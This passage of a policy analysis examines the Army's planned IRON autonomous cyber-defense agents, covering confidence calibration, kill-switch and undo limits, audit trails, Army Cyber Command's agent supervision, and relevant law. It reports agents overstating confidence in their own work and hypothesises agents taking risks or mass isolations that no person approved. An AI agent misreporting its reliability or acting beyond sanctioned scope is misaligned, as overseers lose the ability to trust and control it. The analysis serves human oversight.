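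Within each generation, the larger model was better calibrated than the smaller one. This is a problem for Griffin because the Army has asked bidders to keep token costs down. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model, had the worst score, 0.367. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, used a preview version of Flash-Lite to judge 169 security alerts for 20 cents, compared with $1.99 for the larger Gemini 4. Across a network as large as the Army's, that difference would be a strong reason to choose the cheaper model, but unreliable confidence scores would make the thresholds less meaningful.

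Questions with four possible answers are a long way from running an agent on a network. The closest evidence on agents comes from programming. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, had agents attempt 100 difficult software repairs, then had other agents, built on the same models, inspect the results and estimate the chance that each repair worked. They compared the average estimates with the actual success rates:

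| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Telling the inspecting agents to look for bugs, rather than to check that the repair was correct, reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Kaddour and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Barkan and colleagues in which every model tested was systematically overconfident on coding tasks. All these models are older than the ones a company could use for Griffin now. Newer models may do better, but not necessarily, since Flash-Lite was among the newest Google models tested in *ConfidenceBench* and did worse than Google's previous generation.

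Engineers can correct much of this. If past cases show that a system is right half the time when it states 90 percent, they can convert its 90 into a 50. Kaddour and colleagues found that this kind of correction almost eliminated the average gap between confidence and success for the GPT agents. But the agents were only slightly better than chance at telling good repairs from bad ones, and the correction could not improve that much. After correction, an agent like this would give nearly every repair a probability close to 35 percent. That figure would be accurate on average, but no threshold could use it to separate good repairs from bad ones.

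A model's internal signals may be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that several models stated confidence 60 to 78 points above their accuracy on a hard test, and well above the probabilities they had internally assigned to their answers. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models hold fairly accurate internal information about whether they are right, but that their stated confidence barely reflects it. The researchers improved calibration four- to sevenfold by reading that information and adjusting the stated confidence to match. Customers usually can't do this with a commercial model, because its owner seldom gives access to its inner workings. The Army could make that access a condition of a larger contract.

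Canale trained a small model to sort alerts in a simulated corporate network and found that it gave 90 percent confidence for every answer, because it had learned to repeat the figure in all its training examples. Any confidence threshold would therefore have let through either all of the model's answers or none of them.

Even a well-chosen threshold can become less accurate over time. Canale also set a malware detector to flag 0.1 percent of harmless files and ran it on data from the following 11 months. In two of those months, the actual rate reached 0.35 and 0.62 percent, although the detector still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost as well as before. If the false alarm rate in the example rose by the same factor as in the worse month, the strict setting would flag six harmless events a day instead of one. Only about half of its actions would then be right, below the 80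 percent that the mission server requires.

The share of correct actions also depends on the number of attacks. On a day with five attacks instead of ten, the strict setting would act on three attacks and one harmless event, so 75 percent of its actions would be right. On a day with 100 attacks, about 98 percent would be right. The power to adjust thresholds is therefore valuable, but only if someone uses it regularly. Li notes that such improvised thresholds need manual tuning and come with no guarantee about the error rate.

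A safer design would depend less on the model's confidence. In Canale's recommended system, fixed rules send the riskiest alerts to analysts before the AI model sees them, and the model may close one of the others only if it is at least 90 percent confident that the alert is harmless. Of the 127 attacks the system detected in three simulated runs, 102 reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The model dismissed none of the other 25 as harmless, but in three further runs it dismissed four of 23. Canale tested closing alerts, not isolating computers, but the Army could apply the same idea by denying IRON permission to isolate certain servers.

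### What the kill switch can still stop

According to DefenseScoop, the kill switch stops "pending" actions. An action is pending only if IRON has to wait before carrying it out, and the public accounts give no waiting time for any tier. If IRON sent an isolation command as soon as a score passed the threshold, and the security tool cut the computer off two seconds later, nobody could reach the switch in time. The Army would have to build in a delay for the switch to be useful. A one-minute delay may be worthwhile before isolating a mission server, where a mistake could do serious harm, but on the sergeant's laptop it might mostly give the thief more time.

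The requirement to stop actions "within seconds" also covers only the time after someone presses the switch. If a faulty update made IRON isolate one computer every second, and an officer needed five minutes to notice the pattern and be sure of it, IRON would isolate 300 computers before the officer pressed the switch and only a handful more before it stopped. A limit on how many computers IRON may isolate in an hour without new permission would contain this failure even if nobody were watching. The public accounts do not mention such a limit.

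Pressing the kill switch would not reconnect those 300 computers, and it might not halt a patch that a thousand machines have begun to install. Some commands may also be queued in the security tools for laptops that are turned off. IRON would have already handed those commands over, so stopping IRON might not stop them. The Army should test for this during the pilot, because an officer who has pressed the kill switch will not expect more computers to drop off the network an hour later.

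The switch also stops correct actions, which made up six of every seven under the strict setting. Stopping everything makes sense if IRON has malfunctioned, but an analyst who doubts a single isolation should be able to cancel it separately. DefenseScoop's account does not mention a way to do that. It also describes the switch as applying to higher tiers, so minor actions such as temporary blocks might continue. That could be deliberate, since it would leave the network some protection while people work out what went wrong. But a thousand wrong temporary blocks would not be minor, and administrators would want a way to stop those too.

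### What undo cannot give back

Administrators can use the undo function on actions that have already taken effect. DefenseScoop describes it as reversing commands, but it can't change what happened while a command was in force.

If IRON wrongly isolates a server that relays requests for medical evacuation, an administrator who notices ten minutes later can reconnect it with every setting intact. But a helicopter that should have left ten minutes earlier will still be on the ground. Restoring a server also can't undo the delay to an order that arrived after the unit had moved.

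Some technical effects are also hard to undo, such as a bad patch that leaves a computer unable to start. If an administrator has changed the firewall by hand since IRON acted, restoring the earlier configuration could erase that change too. And if IRON correctly disconnects an intruder but an analyst thinks this was a mistake and undoes it, the intruder is reconnected.

Undo is most useful when the harm of a mistake grows slowly, because a quick reversal then lowers *C* in the rule. Suppose the mission server's *C* of 200 comes from a full day's outage, and a quick reversal would cut it to 20. The threshold for automatic isolation would fall from 80 percent to about 29 percent, and IRON could reasonably act alone in many more cases. But if the server is supporting an operation that will be over in half an hour, nearly all the harm may come in the first few minutes. *C* then stays near 200,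 and the threshold should stay at 80 percent. The Army would be wrong to count an action as low-risk merely because it can be undone. It also has to know how soon someone will undo it and what the computer is doing in the meantime.

### Attacks that leave no ticket

The audit trail lets people find out what IRON did, correct the settings and, if necessary, hold someone responsible, but only after IRON has acted. A useful ticket would record the evidence, the confidence score, the threshold in force and the person who set it. Without the threshold and that person's name, an investigator could see that IRON isolated a server at 85 percent confidence but not who decided that 85 was enough. The solicitation requires that administrators be able to audit the thresholds, which may cover this, but the public accounts do not describe what a ticket must contain.

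IRON would have to record its reasons as it handles a case, because running the case again may not reproduce them. Gemini 4 could give different verdicts on the same alert, although Flash-Lite's verdicts on all 169 alerts stayed the same when Canale repeated a test. AIDA, the design by Tsegai and colleagues, has a better way of keeping a record. Its agents write the evidence they retrieve, the proposed verdict and the challenge to that verdict in a ledger that they can add to but not rewrite.

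A more basic problem is that no ticket is required when IRON dismisses an alert. Tsegai and colleagues warn that such an alert may get no further review. In their experiment, four of the five standard designs dismissed at least 88 percent of the attack alerts when an agent's searches found no records. The agents often treated an empty result as a sign that all was well, when it showed only that one search had found nothing.

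Under the strict setting, a day's audit trail would contain seven tickets, six of them for correct actions. An officer reading them would see a system that is right 86 percent of the time and would have no sign of the four attacks it left alone. The officer would also hear from the user whose computer IRON had wrongly isolated. Over time, this could lead administrators to keep raising the thresholds, because they would see the harm from wrong actions much more often than the harm from failing to act.

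The Army could correct for this by having IRON log the alerts it dismisses and having analysts check some of them, but it matters which ones they check. A random sample of 100 alerts from the 9,993 that got no automatic response would have only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the four attacks. The 102 alerts just below the strict threshold would include three of the attacks.

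## How does Army Cyber Command decide which risks an agent may take?

Army Cyber Command will run IRON and will probably have a large say in choosing its confidence thresholds. The command has not publicly explained how it will choose them. But it has been using its own AI agents since the spring of 2026, and how it supervises them is the best available clue to how it might supervise IRON.

Those agents come from Task Force Lexington, which is separate from Project Griffin. Most public information about them comes from talks that Eubank, the head of the command, gave at conferences in August and October. Press accounts of the talks describe in some detail how people train and oversee the agents, but they include no error rates.

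### From a job description to the live network

Each agent starts with a single human work role. For example, a host analyst examines individual computers for signs of an intruder, and an exploitation analyst studies ways into a target's network. "You name the work role, we're creating," Eubank said in August, according to DefenseScoop. By then, some agents were playing the attacker on the command's red team.

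The agent also gets a job qualification record. A soldier's record lists the tasks they must perform in front of a trainer before doing the job unsupervised. For example, a host analyst might have to find a program that starts automatically when a laptop boots and work out whether it belongs there. The Army has not released the agents' records or said what counts as a pass.

Training continues in a sandbox, a practice network cut off from the real one. The agent then goes on a mission "with a human watching," Eubank said, according to AFCEA. If it makes a mistake, someone teaches it the right method, and it "goes back in and retrains itself." TechRadar adds that people review an agent's output before directing it to the next task. In October, Eubank said the task force had let agents into the Army's live network "over time," DefenseScoop reported.

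Retraining could mean adjusting the AI model itself or rewriting the harness, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and limits. Lexington develops both. Adjusting a model to fix one fault can make it worse at something else, so a retrained agent may no longer meet the standard for the qualification it earned before. Repeating the whole test after every change would be sensible, and is far easier with software than with soldiers. Eubank has not said whether the team does this.

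Lexington's team of about ten civilians and service members took about 45 days to create and train agents that could imitate human workflows. By August the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" searching the DODIN every day. In the human force, a mission element is a group that a larger team sends out on a particular job. Eubank did not explain how many agents are in each agentic element or whether the elements also include people.

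By October, Lexington had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team made of agents. Cyber Protection Teams defend the networks that military operations depend on. *179th Cyber Protection Team Integrates Artificial Intelligence into Defensive Cyber Operations Training* (Hull, 2026) describes soldiers from one team practicing how to protect the systems behind troop movements, supply and medical support. An agent version would be a big step beyond a few narrow roles, but Eubank described agents in training and in the sandbox, and he did not claim that a complete team of them was defending the live network.

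Using human job standards gives officers something to measure an agent against, because they already know what a qualified host analyst should be able to do. Eubank also treats the method as a safeguard. He said in August that because every agent trains in a work role, "there's no rogue things going on here."

A qualification record covers what an agent can do when asked, so an agent could pass every item and still do something nobody asked for. Tests for people can be short because examiners assume that trainees have common sense. Nobody needs to ask a trainee whether they would disconnect a field hospital to get rid of a virus. An agent may pass the same test without having that common sense.

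The network also keeps changing. Southwest Ledger's *Army leaders discuss human-machine teams, artificial intelligence-enabled agents*, which draws on an Army press release, quotes Eubank as saying that today's network will be different in 90 days. By late November, an agent that qualified in August may therefore have been working on a network that no longer resembled its sandbox.

### The daily meeting and the governance board

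Eubank said in August that he and his staff "sit down as a group" each day to work out the guardrails for the agents. For each risk, they ask whether a human should answer it or an agent can. At the time, he said, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf."

By October the arrangement seemed more formal. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that military personnel watch agents perform routine tasks, and that a governance board within the command decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Ceder's sentence about the board is muddled, because both options it lists leave the agent working without a person. Eubank explained the decision more clearly, saying that the headquarters watches the agents "learn and grow" and then determines "what we should let them do on their own" and what still needs a human in the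 loop.

Ceder does not report who sits on the board, what evidence its members consider or whether they have ever released an agent from supervision. As of mid-October they apparently had not, since Eubank also said, "All work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop."

That phrase, taken strictly, probably doesn't describe all of the agents' work. According to Ceder, each team of agents checked in daily with its human team. An agent that ran one search a minute would run 1,440 between check-ins, and nobody could have approved them all. Eubank may have meant that agents can search freely but need approval to change anything, which would be a reasonable rule. Or he may have been using the phrase loosely, as he seemed to in August when he described people as both "in and on the loop."

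The distinction matters for predicting how the command would treat IRON. If Lexington's agents only search and report, six months of good results would show that they can analyze competently, but much less about how they would behave with the power to disconnect a server.

### Doing a task alone and accepting a risk

The board decides what an agent may do by itself. That decision is separate from whether the agent may accept operational risk, which is the chance that an action or a failure to act harms a military mission. Accepting a risk means judging that the benefit is worth the chance of harm and taking responsibility for a bad result.

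Nobody can reprimand an agent or relieve it of command, so an agent can't be held accountable. In that sense, Eubank's statement that humans are all responsible for risk would remain true even if agents ran the whole network. But agents could then take risks that no person had considered beforehand.

In the example of the supply sergeant's laptop, a captain might read the evidence and approve the isolation, in which case a person has considered that particular risk. Or the captain might have given agents standing permission to isolate any ordinary laptop at 90 percent confidence. An agent that then isolates the sergeant's laptop acts alone, but the captain accepted the risk in advance. The agent might also find a server that the captain's rule does not cover, weigh a possible theft against a possible outage, and disconnect the server. In that case the agent has in practice accepted the risk,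 because no person considered it.

Eubank's August statement rules out only what the agent did to the server. It allows the captain's standing permission for laptops, and the solicitation describes IRON as working in roughly that way. Eubank could therefore truthfully repeat the statement after IRON had begun isolating computers without anyone's approval. The October statement is stronger because a human in the loop, if Eubank meant the phrase strictly, would also have to approve isolating the sergeant's laptop.

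The permission also has to be narrow. After seeing a month of results, the captain can probably foresee the effects of "isolate ordinary laptops at 90 percent," but "defend the network" could lead to almost anything.

Agents can also create operational risk without changing anything on a computer. If one of the 17 mission elements searches a headquarters' computers and reports that they are clean, and nobody checks again, the Army is relying on the agent's judgment that no intruder is there. A missed intruder could do more damage than a needless isolation. Unless people were rechecking the computers that agents had cleared, agents had probably taken on some risk by August. The governance board could easily overlook this risk because searching looks like a routine task that an agent can do unsupervised.

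### Different rules for war

After the tabletop exercise in April, the command began considering which risks agents may take. Eubank told his staff to work out "what that risk acceptance continuum looks like," Breaking Defense reported. Under such a continuum, an agent's freedom would depend on the circumstances rather than on a single rule. The Army has not published one, and it isn't clear that one exists yet.

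Pugh asked whether the degree of human involvement should vary with the situation. If the Army faced many cyberattacks during a conflict, he said, "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime."

This sounds like common sense, but war raises the cost of mistakes as well as the cost of delay. The threshold rule from the previous section, *C* / (*C* + *L*), makes the effect easy to see. For the mission server, the harm of a wrong isolation (*C*) was 200 and the harm of a delay (*L*) was 50, which gave a threshold of 80 percent. Suppose that in wartime a delay becomes four times as harmful:

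200 / (200 + 200) = 50 percent

The agent should now act on much weaker evidence. But if the server is directing a battle, a wrong isolation may also become four times as harmful:

800 / (800 + 200) = 80 percent

War justifies more autonomy only where the harm from delay grows faster than the harm from mistakes. That is likely for an office laptop, whose user can wait if the agent makes a mistake, and much less likely for the systems that troops are using to fight.

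Even then, the Army's appetite for risk may not need to change. In a heavy attack, a larger share of alerts are real, so more of them pass the same threshold. Analysts also fall behind, so approval takes longer and *L* rises. Both effects would lead IRON to act alone more often, even though the Army would be no more willing to disconnect its own computers by mistake. Its appetite would change only if officers decided to accept more mistakes for the same benefit. If Pugh means that, the Army should say so openly, because it is a much bigger decision than adjusting the settings to suit the conditions.

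Someone must also decide when wartime rules begin. If they took effect automatically once attacks reached a certain volume, an enemy could launch many crude attacks to loosen the agents' limits, then trick the agents into isolating computers the Army needs. A named officer should probably make the change, and could do so before an operation to avoid delay.

It would also be unwise to use the wartime settings for the first time in a war. If agents had always worked with human approval until then, the command would have no record of how they behave without it. Regular exercises on part of the live network would provide that record, but the Army would have to accept some additional risk in peacetime.

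### Reducing the guardrails

Eubank's other approach is to loosen the limits on agents gradually. His staff ask what people have learned from operating, defending and attacking networks, turn those lessons into guardrails, and then ask "how do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" He compared the agents to new human operators, who are "only allowed to do so much." He told DefenseScoop's reporter and others in October that as the agents learn, "we open the framework up."

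A guardrail can limit what an agent may access or when it needs human approval. Reducing guardrails might therefore mean giving an agent access to ten times as many computers while an analyst still approves every change, or letting it change the same small set of computers without an analyst's approval. Eubank's remarks do not distinguish between the two, so a headline about reduced guardrails may not mean less human approval.

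A good record would be the main evidence for loosening the agents' limits. Eubank said in October that none of the command's agents "have strayed to this point." He presumably meant that they had stayed within their limits, since he has talked about agents making mistakes and going back for more training. This is encouraging, but he didn't say how many tasks the agents had done, so it is hard to judge how much it proves.

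A statistical rule of thumb is that after *n* successes in a row, one can be about 95 percent confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*, provided the cases are independent and alike. After 300 tasks without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. The command would need about 30,000 such tasks to be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

Agents can build up such a record quickly, since 30,000 tasks take three weeks at one a minute. But someone has to check that the tasks were clean, which at a minute each would take 500 hours, or more than 12 weeks of one analyst's time. Strictly speaking, the count should begin again whenever the team retrains the agent. The tasks would also have to resemble the ones the agent will do later, so a perfect record of searching logs would count for little when the board considers whether to let it isolate servers.

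Eubank describes removing guardrails over time but has not said what would make the command restore them. A single bad isolation might be enough, or it might lead only to another round of retraining. It would be better to decide this before an accident, when nobody has to defend the project.

### Six months of work in two days

The argument for giving agents more freedom is mostly about speed. "Our adversaries are doing it at machine speed and we must catch up," Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's chief information officer, said in August, according to TechRadar. Pugh told Breaking Defense that defenders who ignore AI are at a "huge disadvantage," whether they would use it for mundane tasks or to automate much of the work (*Army cyber defenses need 'dedicated funding' for AI, top official says*, 2026). After the April exercise, Eubank asked how the Army could get to a place "where we're not limited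 by human speed anymore."

Eubank said in October that an agent could complete in two days work that had taken an analytics support officer six months. Ceder's account does not specify what the work was, how good the result was or whether the two days included anyone checking it.

Human review greatly reduces the time an agent saves. Six months is about 130 working days, so an agent that does the work in two days is 65 times as fast. Suppose a person can check the result in a tenth of the time it would take to do the work, or 13 days. The whole job then takes 15 days, which is still about nine times as fast as before. Because review takes up 13 of those days, making the agent faster would hardly help, and any commander who wants to go faster will look at the review first. The pressure to drop human checks therefore grows as agents improve, even if no enemy is involved.

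The example has limited relevance to stopping attacks. Work that an officer could spend six months on was evidently not an emergency, so there is time for a person to spend two weeks reviewing it. The case for letting IRON act without approval rests on attacks that do their damage within minutes. A better argument for autonomy in those cases is Eubank's remark, paraphrased by Southwest Ledger, that the Army can't rely on people alone to identify and respond to every vulnerability at the speed required.

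Some delay comes from the organization rather than from human thinking. In the U.S. Army's account of the exercise, Eubank distinguishes "organizational speed" from human speed and machine speed. An analyst may need one minute to assess the sergeant's laptop but half an hour to find the officer who can authorize isolating it. Giving the analyst that authority would remove most of the wait and still leave a person in charge.

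### The commander's decision

In a 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Burak Oktenli, a researcher on authority in autonomous systems, argues that if a system acts by default and finishes before the supervisor can intervene, it has in practice acted without authority. Oktenli writes that the commander is then responsible for the consequences of a decision they never made. The essay is about autonomous military systems in general, including cyber tools, and does not discuss Lexington or Griffin.

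The captain's standing permission partly answers this, because a commander who knowingly allows a class of actions is responsible for the decision to allow them. But Oktenli also objects that each step an agent takes can look harmless while the sequence does serious damage, and this applies to standing permissions too. An agent might have permission to isolate any single laptop in a headquarters. If it isolates 40 of them in ten minutes, it has shut down the headquarters without breaking the rule. A governance board that considers one task at a time could approve every step without considering their combined effect.

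Oktenli opposes slowing machines down to human speed because that would give the enemy the advantage. The essay proposes that a mechanism outside the AI model should check the agent's authority before each action, so that nobody can bypass the agent's limits by manipulating the model. The system would hold a high-stakes action for a fixed time, then abort it unless someone had authorized it. IRON apparently does the opposite and carries out pending actions unless someone stops them.

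Aborting by default suits weapons better than network defense. If a drone holds its fire, the commander can usually decide later, but if an agent leaves an intruder connected, files may be lost for good. Oktenli partly allows for this by letting a system act alone when the stakes are low and the action is reversible. Disconnecting an ordinary laptop would usually meet those conditions, but disconnecting a mission server would not. The command would have to decide whether the agent should disconnect the server or leave it connected by default, and either choice can do serious harm.

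Army Cyber Command will consider much looser supervision for ECHOTRIBBLE, its separate and mainly offensive agent program. *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a public event page that says the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight." The command's technology center and a partner organization chose one company's bid on October 8, and their slides planned a prototype for around November 23. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Biddle that a mandate for autonomous systems to "neutralize threats" was "incredibly dangerous." Biddle also interviewed Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security firm, and William Marcellino of the RAND Corporation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026). Anderson worried that an agent might take down an American water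 utility on the way to its target, and Marcellino said that current AI lacks the knowledge of the world that a soldier uses to recognize when an action is a bad idea. All three were discussing ECHOTRIBBLE, not Griffin. Anderson's worry hardly applies to agents that defend the Army's own network through known security tools, but Marcellino's could apply to any agent that has to judge whether an action is wise.

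### Would IRON follow the same path?

Eubank has not said whether the governance board will decide what IRON may do alone once Task Force Secure is running it, or whether IRON's agents will need job qualification records. The two kinds of agent differ in ways that would make Lexington's method hard to copy, though it would be odd for one headquarters to keep two sets of rules for agents on the same network.

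Lexington builds its own agents, so when one makes a mistake, the people who notice can correct it themselves. IRON's technology will come from outside vendors. Task Force Secure might be able to change an agent's instructions, but if the fault lay in a commercial AI model, the task force would probably have to ask the supplier for a fix or work around the problem. The Army has not published the contracts that determine whether it can demand a fix.

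IRON also spans more than one work role. It is supposed to assess an alert, choose a response and send the command that changes the network. In the human force, an analyst may assess the alert and an administrator may send the command, and an administrator who thinks the analyst is wrong can object. If Task Force Secure gave IRON's agents a separate qualification for each job, they might pass them all, but no one outside IRON could object before it acted. Army Cyber Command could keep that check by having a person, or at least an independently built agent, review the response before IRON carries it out.

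The Army's timetable may be the largest difference. According to Axios, Army Cyber Command planned in April to test new AI tools in its own lab, potentially in cycles of 30 to 90 days, before formally buying them. If Griffin follows that plan and the pilot began with the awards in late October, it would end by late January 2027. Lexington began in April, and about six months later Eubank still described all of its agents' work as having a human in the loop. At that pace, people would still be approving IRON's actions when its pilot ended.

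## Which laws and military rules apply to autonomous cyber defense?

According to AFCEA, Pugh acknowledged in August that Griffin raises "different levels of policy and legal questions" but did not list them. The most important question is whether a person must approve each change that IRON makes inside the Army's own network, and none of the public rules appears to require this. The rules require people to remain responsible for the system and to be able to shut it off, and they are much stricter when a military agent enters another party's network.

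### The weapons directive

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover cyber systems such as Griffin, although it is usually cited in arguments about military autonomy. The most recent public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," but it explicitly excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities." The Congressional Research Service (2026) confirmed in March that the exclusion still applied.

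The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons. This probably excludes IRON, since it is hard to see how cutting off one of the Army's own laptops could be a use of force. IRON would most likely still fall outside the directive if the Pentagon dropped the exclusion for cyberspace.

The directive may already have changed, so anyone relying on its 2023 exclusions would need to check for a newer version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the directive had never before had a fixed revision schedule. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending. The deadline was September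 3.

Even for weapons, the directive's requirement for human judgment does not mean a person must approve every shot. It allows weapons that engage only targets an operator has selected, weapons that an operator can watch and halt, and weapons that select and engage targets without further intervention. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. However, the directive waives that review for certain supervised systems that defend staffed bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" and target objects, not people.

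This is close to the Army's case for Griffin. Applying the weapons directive to IRON by analogy would therefore put a human on the loop, not in it. The analogy is imperfect because a base defense system fires at incoming threats, whereas every isolation IRON orders cuts one of the Army's own computers off from the network.

One of the directive's requirements would still be worth adopting. An autonomous weapon must finish an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for more input. For IRON, a similar rule could be the cap on isolations suggested earlier.

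### Inside the Army's network and outside it

Military doctrine on cyberspace mainly distinguishes between defensive measures inside the network that a force is defending and those outside it. Joint Publication 3-12, the manual on cyberspace operations for all the services, explains this distinction in its 2018 edition, though a later edition may differ in detail. Internal measures include hunting for intruders, isolating compromised computers and blocking traffic. External measures affect other systems without their owners' permission, usually in foreign countries. One example is breaking into the server through which a thief controls the sergeant's laptop and deleting the thief's software.

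In doctrine, "response actions" means only measures taken outside the network, so isolating the laptop is not a response action, although Pugh and the security industry call it one. An official who tells a lawyer that an agent will carry out "response actions" may therefore cause more alarm than intended.

A commander who is responsible for a network can generally order measures inside it under standing authority, much as a company's IT department can disconnect the company's own machines. To act outside the network, a force needs a specific military order, coordinated across commands and agencies, with a defined scope and rules of engagement, because some of these operations could amount to a use of force. Under section 395 of Title 10 of the US Code, the secretary of defense must also notify Congress's defense committees of certain sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, but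 not of a measure such as disconnecting a laptop.

According to IC News, IRON is meant for the Army's own portion of the network. All the actions the Army has named so far seem to fall inside it. The Army has not published its own classification of these actions, so the table applies the 2018 doctrine and adds one outside action for comparison.

| Action | Where it takes effect | Likely category |
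|---|---|---|
| Isolating a laptop or server | An Army computer | Internal defensive measure |
| Temporary firewall block | An Army firewall, even if the blocked address is abroad | Internal defensive measure |
| Patching | Army computers | Routine network security, or an internal measure during an attack |
| Deleting software from an attacker's server (not a known IRON action) | Someone else's computer | Response action outside the network |

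The military counts leased computing services as part of its network, so a server that the Army rents from a cloud company would normally be inside that network. The office network of a company that repairs Army trucks would be outside it, even if it holds Army data. An Air Force server is inside the military's network but outside the Army's portion, so the Army would need the Air Force's agreement, or an order from a headquarters above both, to disconnect it.

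Deception, which Pugh has mentioned as a use for AI tools, could cross the line between internal defense and action outside the Army's network almost unnoticed. A fake file on an Army server is an internal measure. If the file runs code on a thief's computer when opened, perhaps to locate it, the Army has acted on a machine it doesn't own. An agent that builds decoys might not distinguish between the two, and an internet address often doesn't identify the machine's owner. The safest limit is to give IRON no tool that can change anything outside the Army's network. The two enforcement points named in press reports, Tychon and Microsoft Defender, help because they manage the Army's own computers.

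Whether an action needs a specific order depends on who owns the affected system, so the requirement is a poor guide to how much harm the action could do. Under standing authority, a commander can order the isolation of the server that relays medical evacuation requests, which could lead to deaths. Deleting malicious software from a rented server abroad needs a specific order, although it might hurt nobody. The light legal requirements for IRON's actions therefore don't show that those actions are low-risk.

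The Privacy Act also applies to records inside the network, such as the sergeant's travel orders. It lets an agency share personal records internally with officers and employees who need them for their duties. An AI agent is neither, so the Army's lawyers would have to decide whether it may read the orders on an analyst's behalf, which is a more immediate legal question for the pilot than any in the weapons directive.

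### Who signs for the risk

Before a military information system goes into use, someone has to accept the risk of running it. The Pentagon's Risk Management Framework, which builds on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives this job to an authorizing official. Engineers test the system and list its weaknesses, and the official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is, the official signs an authorization to operate, which can include conditions.

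That duty cannot pass to software, because NIST's 2018 guide to the framework requires the authorizing official to be a member of the government's own staff. The official can leave much of the preparation to a representative but must make the final decision personally. An AI agent could run the tests and draft the paperwork. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor to the framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation and continuous monitoring. A person must still accept the results of automated checks, though an official who watches a dashboard may look at less of the evidence.

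However, the signature covers the whole system, not each action it takes. An official could authorize IRON in January with automatic isolation switched on, and IRON could isolate the sergeant's laptop in March without anyone breaking the rule. This is consistent with a defense official's comment in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that responsibility rests with the operator and the chain of command, not the software. The comment is about who is responsible for a mistake, not whether a person must review the case before the software acts.

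IRON fits the framework awkwardly because most of the harm it could do would fall on other systems. The evacuation server may have its own authorizing official, who accepted its risks assuming it would stay connected. IRON's authorizing official can accept the risk of running IRON, but perhaps not the risk of a sudden outage on a server that someone else authorized. The commander who runs the network could presumably order the server disconnected anyway. It would be better to get the server owners' agreement beforehand, or to keep IRON away from servers whose owners refuse.

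Patching raises a smaller version of the same problem because a patch alters software that another official has already accepted. Routine updates rarely require a new authorization, but major changes can, and IRON would need a way to tell them apart.

### The Pentagon's AI policy

The Pentagon's general rules for AI fit IRON better than the weapons directive does, but they are vaguer. In February 2020 the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which the 2023 directive reprints. Personnel must use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for the AI they use. Systems must have well-defined uses and auditable methods, and people must be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. IRON's kill switch and service tickets would partly meet these principles. But "appropriate" does not specify how much judgment is needed, and the principles do not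 require anyone to exercise it before each action.

It is unclear how much weight the principles still carry. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reads the order as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. In February and March, the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute suggests that a supplier's terms of use won't keep a person in the loop if the Army decides not to, although it wasn't about network defense.

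Trump's June memorandum, now the main statement of policy, requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable." It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed." A system with no approval step could meet this definition. For example, if IRON isolates the sergeant's laptop and an administrator notices and releases it ten minutes later, the administrator has monitored an outcome and corrected it.

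The memorandum's section on accountability is also narrow. Under it, commanders remain accountable "at every level of command" for protecting free speech, privacy and other civil liberties, but the section doesn't cover an outage on a mission server. Commanders would still be accountable for an outage under ordinary military principles, so Eubank's claim that humans carry all the risk doesn't depend on the memorandum.

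A provision on suppliers is more useful for Griffin. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable an AI system on which troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A vendor could not secretly replace the model inside IRON with a cheaper one and leave the Army using confidence thresholds chosen for the old model. Task Force Secure would have a chance to repeat its tests before the model changed. The provision also means that the Army, not the vendor, must control the kill switch.

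More detailed rules may exist by now. Officials were to issue a policy on the use of AI in national security systems and a classified annex to the memorandum within the same 90 days. Standard methods for testing AI were due within 120 days, by October 3. Any of these could contain a rule on human approval that the public might not see.

Federal law treats systems used for the command and control of forces as national security systems, but it excludes some routine business systems, including those for payroll and logistics. A supply sergeant's inventory software might therefore come under the civilian government's AI rules, set out in a 2025 Office of Management and Budget memorandum known as M-25-21. Those rules require human oversight of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. Blocking a laptop would be unlikely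 to qualify. Blocking the evacuation server might, if the server came under the same rules. The White House wants the national security policy to be as consistent with those rules as is appropriate. But human oversight can mean supervision and a way to intervene, so the rules do not necessarily require prior approval.

### What Congress has added

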